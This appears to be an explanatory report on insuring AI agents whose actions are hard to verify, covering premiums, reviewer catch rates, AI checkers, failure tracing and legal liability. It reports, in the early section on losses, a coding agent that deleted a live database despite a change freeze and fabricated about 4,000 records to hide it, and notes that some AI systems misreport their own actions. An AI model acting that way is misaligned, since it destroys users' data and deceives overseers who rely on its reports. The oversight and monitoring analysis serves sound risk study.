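# How AI capability affects insurance risk when actions are hard to verify

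## What liability insurance for an AI agent covers and how it is priced

Liability insurance pays what a business owes other people for harm it has done them, and usually the legal costs of contesting their claims. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools with little or no human approval of each step, so a business that uses one can become liable for a payment or message that no employee saw. Setting a price for this insurance in advance is hard because AI agents keep gaining abilities, so last year's claims may come from a system the business no longer uses. Many of an agent's actions are also hard to check, so often neither the business nor the insurer knows how many were wrong.

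### Losses to the business and losses to others

In 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database even though its user had ordered a freeze on all changes, then generated about 4,000 fake records that hid the damage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for AI insurance by insurers and researchers, lists the case among the typical failures of AI agents. Insurers call this kind of damage a first-party loss because it falls on the policyholder's own data, systems, operations or reputation, whether or not an outsider sues.

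*The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a legal commentary on customer-service bots, describes how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Mr Moffatt, that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days after his flight. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. This is a matter for liability insurance because the passenger suffered the loss first, and it reached the airline only through the ruling. The chatbot could not move money, so an agent that can issue refunds itself has an additional way to cause harm.

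The difference affects pricing because some liability losses never become claims. A business that has lost its own database knows it and has good reason to tell its insurer. A liability claim requires an outsider to notice the harm, complain, and show where it came from, and some victims won't do all three. At present, most AI agent losses of either kind would fall under policies that don't mention them or account for them in the premium. Insurers call this silent cover. Trout and colleagues estimated in March 2026 that it made up over 90% of insurers' exposure.

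### What goes into a premium

A soup maker knows what a can costs before selling it. An insurer finds out the cost of a policy only afterwards, and Werner and Modlin (2016), in *Basic Ratemaking*, a textbook for trainee actuaries, build their account of pricing on that contrast. The premium has to cover estimates of four things:

premium = losses + cost of handling claims + other expenses + underwriting profit

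Actuaries start with losses, which they split into frequency, the number of claims per insured unit, and severity, the average size of a claim. In Werner and Modlin's example, 2 million insured units produce 100,000 claims costing $300 million, so frequency is 5%, severity is $3,000, and each unit must contribute $150 to cover losses, before legal costs and broker commissions. For home insurance, the unit is one house for one year. For an AI agent, a firm's revenue is a poor unit, because one firm may use AI to summarise a few documents while another of the same size runs many customer-service agents. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers meter actual use instead. Expected loss, the average yearly cost of harm, is then the number of actions in a year, times the harmful error rate, times the share of those errors that nobody catches, times the average loss.

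What the agent does has a large effect on the insurer's cost of investigating and defending claims, but little effect on other expenses, such as brokers' commissions and office salaries. In *Premium Foundations*, a chapter of an open actuarial textbook, Sahasrabuddhe groups legal defence costs with claim payments because spending more on defence can reduce the payout.

The remaining part is the risk load, which pays for the capital an insurer holds against unusually bad years. The people who provide that capital want a return because they could lose it. In Sahasrabuddhe's example, the insurer holds $1 of capital for every $2 of premium, its owners want 12% a year after tax, and the tax rate is 30%. That requires a pre-tax profit of 12% × ½ ÷ 0.7, or 8.6% of premium. Investing the capital at 5% earns 2.5% of premium, which leaves 6.1% for policyholders to pay. If losses are so erratic that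 the insurer needs $1 of capital for every $1 of premium, the load doubles to about 12% on the same assumptions.

Two policies with the same expected loss can warrant different premiums. An insurer can easily budget for a thousand small errors that reliably cost a total of $100,000 a year. A one-in-ten chance each year of a single $1 million loss has the same average cost, but the insurer must hold far more capital to cover it. Trout and colleagues expect losses from AI agents to drift towards this pattern of rare, large losses if nobody controls the agents' worst failures.

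A premium also depends on who buys the policy and what they do once they have it. Moral hazard is the tendency to take fewer precautions when someone else pays for the loss. In *Insurance of Agentic AI*, Zhu (2026) expects to see it in insured businesses that monitor an agent less closely or pass fewer cases to a human. Adverse selection occurs at the point of sale, when an insurer charges everyone the same price and the riskiest customers are the most likely to buy. Two customer-service agents can look alike on an application form even though only one has output filters and a competent human supervising it. If both are quoted the same average price, the business with the better safeguards will find it too high and may decline cover.

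Insurers have long used a retention, the part of a loss that the policyholder pays, to reduce moral hazard. A driver who pays the first $500 of any repair still has a reason to park carefully. But many of an AI agent's errors will be small enough to fall within the retention, so the policyholder will pay for them and the insurer may never hear of them. The insurer could then miss a run of small errors that might have been the best warning of a large one.

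### Capability, reliability and delegated authority

An AI agent's capability, reliability and delegated authority are separate, as they are for an accountant. A brilliant accountant can be careless, and a careful one may have a company card with a $500 limit or signing power over the whole account. Capability is the range and difficulty of the tasks a system can complete. Reliability is how consistently it completes those tasks without harmful error. Delegated authority is what the business allows it to do without human approval, so it is not a property of the model.

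The best evidence that capability and reliability can diverge comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each five times on the same tasks. One of its measures, a consistency score, shows how predictable a model's result on a task is, regardless of whether the model tends to succeed or fail. If a model succeeds on a share p of its attempts, its score for that task is (2p − 1)². A model that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36.

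AI agents' accuracy rose rapidly over 24 months, but their overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains in a simulated customer-service job and almost none in open-ended research tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to do a task. For an insurer, one error-free test run is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that an agent will handle the same case correctly next week.

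In the customer-service test, the most capable model from each provider broke the rules least often, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models. The test had only 26 tasks and a language model judged the violations, so insurers should not set rates from these results. They do suggest that greater capability may reduce the number of harmful errors while leaving an agent's behaviour hard to predict, and a premium has to cover both the errors and the unpredictability.

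An agent's authority can affect risk far more than either factor. Zhu notes that the same model is a modest risk as a drafting tool under constant supervision and a much larger one inside a payment system. He treats the degree of autonomy as a main rating variable because it affects both the frequency and size of claims. In practice, authority is often a setting. A developer asking on a Shopify forum about essential guardrails for autonomous refunds proposed a cap of about $200 per refund and an automatic pause after a streak of errors. Raising that cap to $2,000 would increase the maximum loss from one bad refund tenfold without changing the model's capability.

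A business that buys a stronger model usually wants to give it more work and stop paying people to watch it. Rabanser and colleagues describe the human reviewer as a backstop that has let coding assistants spread despite their imperfect reliability. Without the reviewer, every error that person would have caught goes through. A better model can therefore lead to higher losses, depending on how far errors fall compared with how far the model's authority grows.

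### A retailer's refund and payments agent

As an example, an invented online retailer uses an AI agent to answer customers, issue refunds and pay suppliers. All its figures are illustrative.

At first, the agent runs on a weaker model under close review. It can send refunds of up to $200 on its own, and a clerk checks these every evening. It can prepare larger refunds and all supplier payments, but a clerk must approve each one before the money is sent.

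Then the retailer switches to a stronger model, which can settle complicated disputes and match invoices to orders. Managers raise the refund limit to $2,000 and let the agent pay supplier invoices of up to $20,000 without approval. The evening reading stops, and a clerk instead checks a sample of transactions after they have gone through.

The retailer's liability insurance would cover errors that cost a customer or supplier money the retailer must make good, such as charging a card twice or leaving a supplier unpaid so that it has to borrow in the meantime. An overly generous refund is the retailer's own loss, which is insured only if the retailer also buys first-party cover.

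### Three meanings of "hard to verify"

Verifying an action means establishing whether it was correct. People who call an AI agent's actions hard to verify may mean any of three difficulties, which affect different parts of the premium.

An action may be hard to check before it takes effect. Suppose the retailer's agent is about to charge a customer $900 for goods she says she sent back. A clerk can compare the amount with the order in seconds, but finding out whether the parcel is sitting unopened in a warehouse may take days. This difficulty lowers the catch rate, the share of harmful errors stopped before they cause a loss. The agent makes as many mistakes as before, but more of them lead to claims, and the higher claim frequency raises expected loss.

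An error may also go unnoticed for some time. Suja Viswesan, an IBM executive, described to Digital Today a customer-service agent that approved refunds against company policy. The same article describes a drinks maker whose AI system failed to recognise new holiday labels and kept ordering more production until there were hundreds of thousands of surplus units. Each step in such a sequence may look harmless, but the cost grows as the error repeats until somebody notices. Slow detection therefore mainly raises severity, at least where the policy treats a run of errors from one fault as one loss.

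Employee fraud gives a rough idea of how much delayed detection can increase losses. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds caught within six months and $1.12 million for those that ran for more than five years, according to *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends* by the accounting firm Porte Brown. Part of that gap may exist because senior managers can both steal more and hide it better. The comparison with AI agents is also loose because an agent can make as many transactions in an afternoon as an embezzler makes in months.

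Slow discovery also makes it harder for an insurer to set reserves and renewal prices. Werner and Modlin describe claims that are "incurred but not reported", meaning the harm has happened but the insurer has not heard of it. The insurer must estimate how much money to set aside for these claims. If the retailer has no claims in its first year with the stronger model, the agent may have done well, or its mistakes may not have surfaced yet. The insurer must quote a renewal price without knowing which, so it includes that uncertainty in the risk load.

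The last difficulty is proving what the agent did. Li, in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article for actuaries, cites the case of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory, whose inbox an AI agent deleted. The emails were plainly gone, but it was much harder to reconstruct exactly what the agent had done and why. Li blames thin records and the fact that an agent may act differently when given the same input again, so re-running it cannot settle what happened. Trout and colleagues warn that without logs, the insurer's claims staff have little to go on beyond the policyholder's own account.

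Provability is the chance that a victim can show what the system did and that it caused the harm. Low provability can raise the premium because disputed claims take longer to investigate and defend, which adds to handling costs, and their outcomes are harder to predict, which adds to the risk load. It can also lower the premium, because the insurer may pay nothing to a customer who cannot show that the retailer's agent caused her loss. The harm is just as large in that case, but the customer bears it. A low premium can therefore mean either that the agent is safe or that its victims have trouble proving their case.

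A remedy for one of these difficulties may do little for another. An approval step can stop a bad payment, but it doesn't help anyone spot a fault that has already got past it. Detailed logs help a victim prove a claim, which may increase what the insurer pays, but they prevent a bad payment only if someone acts on them in time. Monitoring, the ongoing observation of an insured system or its operator, can help with any of these difficulties, depending on what is recorded and who can intervene.

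The retailer has already given its agent more authority and cut back its review. Monitoring is worth buying if the losses it prevents, plus any saving in the risk load, exceed its cost. But even if it saves the retailer several times its cost, the risk could remain higher than when a clerk reviewed a weaker model's work, leaving the retailer's customers and suppliers more exposed than they were before the switch.

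## Finding out which actions can be checked and how many errors the checks catch

To estimate how many of an agent's errors will become losses, an insurer needs to know which actions somebody checks and how good those checks are. Three economists have proposed a theory of which work is worth checking. Experiments on how well checks perform have had mostly discouraging results so far.

### Which work is worth checking

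Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), give every task in the economy two costs. One is the cost of having an AI agent do it:

cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

A task is complex in this sense when a good result depends on many things that are hard to measure, as in business strategy. The other is the cost of finding out whether the agent did the task properly:

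cost to verify = expert's wage × delay before the truth appears ÷ expert's experience

The delay before a mistake comes to light matters even if the expert spends only minutes on the work, because whoever approves the work remains responsible until then. This delay can range from milliseconds, for a programmer learning that a line of code won't compile, to years, for an investor learning that a start-up was a bad bet. Experienced people can often predict the outcome without waiting, which makes checking less expensive, but they also charge more. If an expert with twice the experience charges more than twice as much, hiring her makes checking more expensive overall.

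A business gives a task to an agent if the cost to automate is below a person's wage for it. It can afford a check if the cost to verify is below its verification budget, the most it will pay to make sure the agent got the task right. That budget may be too low if other people bear much of the harm. The two comparisons sort tasks into four zones:

| | Checking costs less than the budget | Checking costs more than the budget |
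|---|---|---|
| Agent costs less than a person | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Agent costs more than a person | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The retailer can quickly compare a refund with the original order, so this check belongs in the safe industrial zone. Confirming that the customer has returned the item is slow, so an agent that pays on the customer's word could be in the runaway risk zone. A scanner that logs parcels as they reach the warehouse would shorten the delay and might bring the task back into the safe zone.

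The verifiable share is the part of agents' work that people can afford to check. Suppose agents are worth using for 50 of 100 equally large tasks, and people can affordably check 30 of those 50. The verifiable share is then 0.3 of all tasks but 0.6 of the work that agents do. Catalini and colleagues count only agents' work when they calculate how much bad output gets through:

unverified, misaligned output = (1 − alignment) × (1 − verifiable share) × agent labour

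Alignment runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely agents' work follows what people wanted. Agent labour is the amount of work agents do. With alignment of 0.9, a verifiable share of 0.6 and agent labour of 1, bad output is 0.1 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.04. If labour doubles and the verifiable share falls to 0.5, bad output rises to 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.10, two and a half times as much, although alignment is unchanged. The extra labour alone would have raised it to 0.08, and the smaller verifiable share accounts for the rest.

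Catalini and colleagues expect these changes to happen together. More computing power lets AI agents do more work, but people need time to check it, so businesses eventually have to check samples rather than everything, as the retailer already does.

### What the model leaves out

The model is theoretical, and Catalini and colleagues don't estimate alignment or the verifiable share for any real business. Its result is also an amount of work, which an insurer can't convert into a loss in dollars without knowing how much harm the bad work does. A refund that nobody checks may still be correct, and a ten-cent error hardly matters.

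Multiplying the two averages assumes that agents do equally well on work that people can check and work that they can't. If all the misaligned output in the worked case fell within the unchecked 40%, the result would be 0.10 instead of 0.04, even without doubling the agent's workload. This is a concern within the model itself, where alignment decays as agents' abilities exceed people's capacity to check their work.

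Difficult work can be easy to check. Catalini and colleagues give the example of mathematical proofs. A computer can check each step of a proof written in a formal language, however hard the proof was to find. Good tests can check code in a similar way, but only the behaviour they cover. By contrast, refunding $30 for a missing parcel takes little ability, but it may be a week before anyone knows whether the parcel was really missing. An insurer therefore can't learn much from a benchmark of an agent's abilities about how much of its work people can check.

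*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), a theory of how businesses buy AI services, adds that some checking is expensive only because nobody has invested in tools for it. With such tools, the share of actions that can be checked could rise even as agents take on harder work.

In the model, work counts as safe once someone can afford to check it. The most important omission for insurance is that a business may still skip the check, or the checker may miss the error. Researchers have measured both.

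### How much people still review

People approve fewer of an agent's steps as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, and on nearly a million actions by its customers' agents. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions. The longest one in a thousand stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, although the median stayed near 45 seconds. Among customers' agents, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

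Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching for problems. That may work well for code, where a programmer can undo most mistakes, but an interruption helps the retailer less once a payment has left its account. The evidence also comes from one developer, which used its own model to classify the data, and nearly half of the customers' actions were software engineering.

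Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Most requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users weren't reading them. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they pay more attention to decisions that look important. The retailer's clerk might catch more errors by reviewing the rule an agent is about to apply to a batch of refunds than by approving the refunds one by one.

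*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request for approval gave the user too little information to judge it. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine but doesn't show what the code inside will do.

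Many businesses still supervise their agents closely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems in 26 fields. Of these, 68% ran for at most ten steps before somebody intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the work. How much this should reassure an insurer depends on how many errors those people notice.

### What human reviewers miss

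Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was making the case for its own automated checker. The testers were not protecting their own code, so they may have been less careful than employees would be, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual.

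A smaller experiment gave reviewers more time and better tools. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew the programming language Python to complete six short tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the supplied tests did not reveal. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

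Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors for which the researchers had results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant rated their confidence that they had met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better guide than confidence, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where participants caught the error and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a single average could badly misstate the catch rate for a particular kind of work.

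Seeing the agent fail helped participants catch hidden errors, but perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden errors that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but if the pattern holds, it would matter for a refund agent that is right hundreds of times between mistakes.

A clearer display may not make people's checks more accurate either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes an interface that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

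People often miss one another's errors, even in work they know well. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes earlier trials of scientific peer review. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine, and short training courses helped only modestly.

An insurer should not apply any of these rates directly to a refund desk. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that much of the research uses artificial tasks and indirect measures of success. The experiments still show how far the economic model can understate the problem. In the worked case, people could check 60% of the agents' work. If they caught 40% of the bad output they checked, they would stop only 24% of all bad output. The amount that got through would be 0.1 × 0.76 = 0.076, nearly twice the 0.04 in the model.

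### Whether reviewers lose their skill

More skilled programmers fixed clearly more of the hidden errors in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience of using AI agents made no detectable difference. If a business's reviewers stop doing the underlying work, they could therefore lose skills that familiarity with the agent won't replace.

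Catalini and colleagues include this loss in their model. Experience fades at a constant rate unless people keep practising, and it settles at this level:

long-run experience = (ordinary work + simulated practice) ÷ rate at which experience fades

If automation removes half of all practice and nobody replaces it, long-run experience halves. If wages stay the same, verification then costs twice as much, and some tasks move out of the safe zone even though the AI system hasn't changed.

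There is still little evidence that this happens. Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, a theoretical paper on liability insurance, cites a 2025 medical study by Budzyń and colleagues in which experienced endoscopists became worse at detecting adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, after using AI routinely. Bauer also cites research by Bastani and colleagues in which unrestricted AI help impaired novices' learning, but treats it separately because the novices had not yet gained the skill. Neither study concerns people checking an agent's payments.

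The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers happened within one session, so it looks more like fatigue or habit, which a break might cure. A clerk who hasn't settled a disputed refund herself for two years may need regular practice instead. An insurer can ask for evidence of that practice, such as the training logs, staffing rosters and drills in handling exceptions that Bauer mentions.

### AI systems that check other AI systems

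In Anthropic's experiment, the automated checker blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and its rate stayed level however long the session lasted. Adding the human reviewers would have made little difference, because they refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the checker let through. That is 5%, compared with 13.6% of all the dangerous commands, so the commands the checker missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

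An AI checker's performance also depends on how much it examines. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an experiment on checking financial data, a Claude model could look up individual lines of a company's accounts. It caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. To judge a business's "AI review", an insurer therefore needs to know which records the reviewer can open and how many it consults.

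Another weakness of low-cost AI checking, Catalini and colleagues warn, is that a checker may have the same blind spots as the agent if their designs and training are similar. The share of nominally verified work would then rise while the true quality of the work fell.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much nine models from seven families overlapped in their errors. Each judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and then calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

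effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation of their errors)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more such judges would never raise the total above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the sentence pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if they had been independent. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. People disagree about many of these sentences, so "wrong" sometimes means only that a model took the minority view. Even so, the difficulty of the items explained only a small part of why the panel did worse than independent judges would have.

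Litvak (2026) reached a seemingly opposite result in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested 11 versions of AI models and commercial review tools. The best caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93. The main difference is that Kohli's judges decided by majority vote, while Litvak counted an error as caught if any one system spotted it.

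Counting every warning catches more errors but also produces more false alarms for someone to sort through. Litvak's best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and he did not measure how many were wrong. If the 11 systems had missed errors independently of one another, together they would have missed almost none. They missed seven, all of them omissions, such as a deleted statement about whether the researchers had reported all their measures. For a refund agent, the equivalent is failing to confirm a return, which leaves no suspicious entry for a checker to notice.

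Buying the checker from another supplier probably helps, but only to a degree. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges mark wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake, and can score models from their own provider especially generously. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by a specialised kind of AI judge, even at a higher effort setting.

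Asking the same system several times is an even weaker check. In Litvak's test, running a model three times on each paper found no additional errors. *VeriHarness* (2026) describes a checker that compares ten attempts at a task. In some cases, all ten attempts contained the same error and the checker upheld it. The checking cost $1.44 or $3.92 a task, depending on the model, which is cheap for a $20,000 invoice but not for a $15 refund.

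The retailer may gain more from giving a checker new information than from adding another model. A second model that reads the same customer email can misread it in the same way. A bank statement or a warehouse scan contains facts the agent may never have seen.

### Tracing a failure through an agent's log

A business that finds an error may still not know where it began. Researchers study this problem with logs of failed tasks in which people have marked the earliest step responsible for the failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains the two usual measures. Step accuracy is how often a method finds that step. Agent accuracy is how often it names the right agent when several worked on the task. Naming the agent is easier because the same agent may appear in the log many times.

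Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, used 184 annotated failures to test a method for finding which agent and step caused a failure. The method learns what normal work looks like, picks out the most unusual fifth of the steps, and gives those steps and their context to a language model. The best combination named the right agent 72.3% of the time and the right step 50.0%. It found the right step only 31.0% of the time on the 58 failures from hand-built systems, which had longer and more complicated logs.

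*FALAT* (2026), which searches backwards through the dependencies between steps, had similar results. Its step accuracy was 46.0% on logs from automatically generated systems and 29.1% on logs from hand-built ones. Using a larger model did not by itself reliably improve results.

Part of the difficulty is that an early mistake can cause later ones that look more suspicious, as *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out. For example, the retailer's agent might misread the due date on an invoice, delay the payment and then tell the supplier that nothing is owed. The message is plainly false, but the agent's first error was misreading the date.

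Methods with this level of accuracy can help an investigator decide where to look, but they are a weak basis for settling a disputed claim. Their accuracy also affects how an insurer should treat a claim that the business says it has dealt with, because the same error may cause more claims if nobody found the faulty step.

### Measuring the catch rate

The catch rate is the product of three shares:

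catch rate = share of errors that reach a check × share of those that the checker spots × share of those stopped in time

If the retailer's clerk checked one transaction in five at random, the catch rate could not exceed 20%, even if she spotted every error in the transactions she checked. Errors she found too late to prevent the loss would lower the rate further.

A business can measure the rate by planting errors, since it then knows how many there are to find. A reasonable procedure for the retailer would be:

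1. List the agent's actions by type and note which outside record would show whether each was right, and when that record becomes available. Some AI systems have misreported their own actions, so the agent's word is not enough.
2. Have experienced staff investigate a random sample of completed actions as thoroughly as they can, to learn what kinds of error the agent really makes.
3. Prepare planted errors of those kinds, including omissions. Examples are a double charge, an invoice with altered bank details and a refund with no record of a return.
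4. Insert them into ordinary work at different times of day, with a separate block that prevents them from taking effect. Reviewers may know that tests happen, but not when.
5. Record whether the reviewer spotted each error, whether she did so in time, how long she took and how many correct actions she wrongly flagged.
6. Calculate a rate for each type of error, then weight the rates by how common each type is in real work.
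7. Repeat the test when the model, the agent's authority or the reviewers' workload changes.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends much the same exercise and calls it habituation testing. It also lists evidence a business can collect every day, such as how quickly people approve actions and how often they edit or reject them. If approvals take two seconds and almost nobody rejects anything, the agent probably has more authority in practice than the written policy gives it.

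Weighting each type of error by how often it occurs in practice can change the catch rate considerably. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of wrong amounts but only 20% of missing steps. A test with equal numbers of each would give a catch rate of 55%, but if missing steps made up 70% of real errors, the correct rate would be 41%. An insurer pricing large claims would also want a separate rate for expensive errors, because a reviewer may catch many small mistakes and miss an expensive one.

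The number of planted errors matters most when the catch rate is high. If reviewers catch 60 out of 100, the true rate is probably between about 50% and 69%, using a standard 95% range. If they catch 95, it is probably between about 89% and 98%. Although the second range is narrower, the share of errors getting through could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, and expected loss rises in proportion to that share.

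A rate measured for one system also does not reliably predict the rate for another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. One needed human review of 39.2% of its work to reach 76% reliability, while the other needed review of 29.6% to reach the same level.

### Signs that a measured rate is too high

Planted errors are often too easy to find. Litvak had to discard his first set because the AI models found them so readily, and he made harder ones by deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. He also warns that his final set may not resemble the errors in real papers. If reviewers find nearly every error in a test, the test may need better errors before its results can be used as evidence that the reviewers are good.

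An agent's own mistakes may also be harder to spot than ones a person invents. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback rewards work that looks right to people. The errors that survive will tend to be those that people overlook. Reviewers could catch a planted error with an obviously wrong amount and still miss these, which is a reason to include mistakes that the agent made and reviewers originally passed.

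Relying on past records is riskier than relying on planted errors. Bauer shows that recorded success rates overstate how often people catch an AI system's failures, because many of the failures they miss are never recorded. The overstatement grows when missed errors are harder to prove. Suppose a clerk catches 60 of 100 errors and customers can prove 10 of the 40 she missed. The records show 60 successes and 10 failures, an apparent catch rate of 86%. If customers could prove only 4, the apparent rate would rise to 94% with no improvement in the clerk's work.

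A business might also estimate its unseen errors by comparing two checkers, much as biologists estimate an animal population from how many animals they catch twice. If one checker finds most of the errors the other found, it presumably finds most errors overall. Anthropic's figures show how this can mislead. The software caught 137 of the 143 dangerous commands that the testers refused, which would suggest a catch rate of 96%, but its real rate was 89%. The estimate would have been that about 35 commands got past both the software and the testers, but 110 did. The testers had mostly refused commands that were also easy for the software to catch, so their results were a poor guide to the ones it missed.

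## Establishing who must pay when no human approved the action

A liability insurer pays for an uncaught error only if its policyholder legally owes the victim compensation. The victim can blame a clerk who approved the payment, but if an AI agent paid on its own, the victim must find fault with the agent's design or the decision to let it act, or show that the business broke a promise.

### What a claimant must prove

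US employers are liable for their employees' carelessness at work, even if the employers themselves were careful. Suppose a clerk at the retailer approves a charge to a stranger's card. The stranger must show that the clerk's carelessness cost her money. If the agent makes the same charge on its own, no employee was careless at that moment, so the stranger must show that the retailer was careless earlier, perhaps by raising the agent's limit without testing it.

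*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo et al., 2024) suggests that US courts could plausibly extend to AI agents the rule that makes employers liable for harm their employees carelessly cause at work. That would close the gap in liability when no human approved the action, but a court would still have to decide what counts as carelessness in software, and whether to compare an agent with a careful human clerk or with other AI agents.

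Most claims would take one of three routes:

| Route | What the claimant must prove | Evidence that may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed her a duty of care, took too little care and so caused her loss | What the business knew about the agent's errors and which safeguards it was running |
| Strict product liability | The product was defective and the defect caused the harm, however careful the maker was | Why the system acted as it did and which version was running |
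| Contract | The defendant broke a promise to her and the breach caused her loss | What the agent promised, if nobody saved the conversation |

Negligence and product liability law developed mainly through cases of injury and property damage. Courts are more reluctant to award damages under either for purely financial losses, which are most of the losses a refund agent causes.

### The user, the deployer, the developer and the model supplier

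The user is whoever gives the agent its instructions. Weil and colleagues expect users to be liable for misusing a system, and for relying on it in ways they know, or should know, are unreasonably dangerous given its limits. If the user is an employee of the retailer, the retailer will normally face the claim. A customer who lies about a return to get a refund has wronged the retailer, so the retailer's liability cover does not apply.

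The retailer is the deployer, and its customers' easiest claim is for breach of contract. A customer whose card the retailer charged twice can prove her claim with her order and bank statement. The reason for the mistake is irrelevant, so a missing log doesn't weaken her case. An unpaid supplier can prove the debt with its own invoice. To also recover the interest on an emergency loan, the supplier must show that the late payment made the loan necessary and that the retailer could have foreseen this.

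MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* recounts how Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own words. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the argument in February 2024. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded the customer, Mr Moffatt, who had kept a screenshot of the conversation, about C$812 including interest and fees. Air Canada said it would comply, which ended the dispute. The tribunal hears small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts, so the case is better evidence of how a judge might reason than of what the law is elsewhere.

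If the retailer bought its agent from a software developer, customers have no contract with that developer, so they would have to prove negligence or a defect. Weil and colleagues note that, for driverless cars, a software maker's liability may depend on whether the law treats its code as a product or a service. Even where software is a product, one wrong payment does not prove a defect, because a well-designed agent will sometimes make mistakes. The claimant would want to know how often this mistake happens and whether a safer design would have prevented it. The developer holds the relevant records, and if it has since replaced the model, the claimant may be unable to test the version that harmed her.

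The retailer has a contract with the developer and may try to recover what it paid its customers. The law firm Baker Botts, in *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*, advises businesses to check what their suppliers have promised to reimburse and the maximum amount the contract allows. If that maximum is one year's fees of $12,000, the retailer and its insurer bear at least $488,000 of a $500,000 loss.

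A fourth company may supply the underlying model. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that in May 2025 a US federal judge let most claims over a teenager's suicide proceed against both Google and the maker of the Character.AI chatbot. The ruling did not decide whether either company was at fault, but it suggests that a company further up the supply chain cannot count on having the claims against it dismissed early. Such a company would naturally argue that the deployer's instructions, tools or limits caused the harm. Settling that dispute means tracing the failure to a particular step in the agent's log, and current methods often identify the wrong step.

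The route a claimant chooses can also determine which insurance policy applies. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* that the same loss could be classed as a cyber incident, a technology error or a professional mistake, depending on what caused it. Two insurers could each have reason to say the other should pay.

### Proving what an AI system told other people

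Google builds and runs AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, so people who sue over them know which company to name. They still have to prove what the system wrote, who read it and how it harmed them, even though different people may see different text and it can change from one day to the next.

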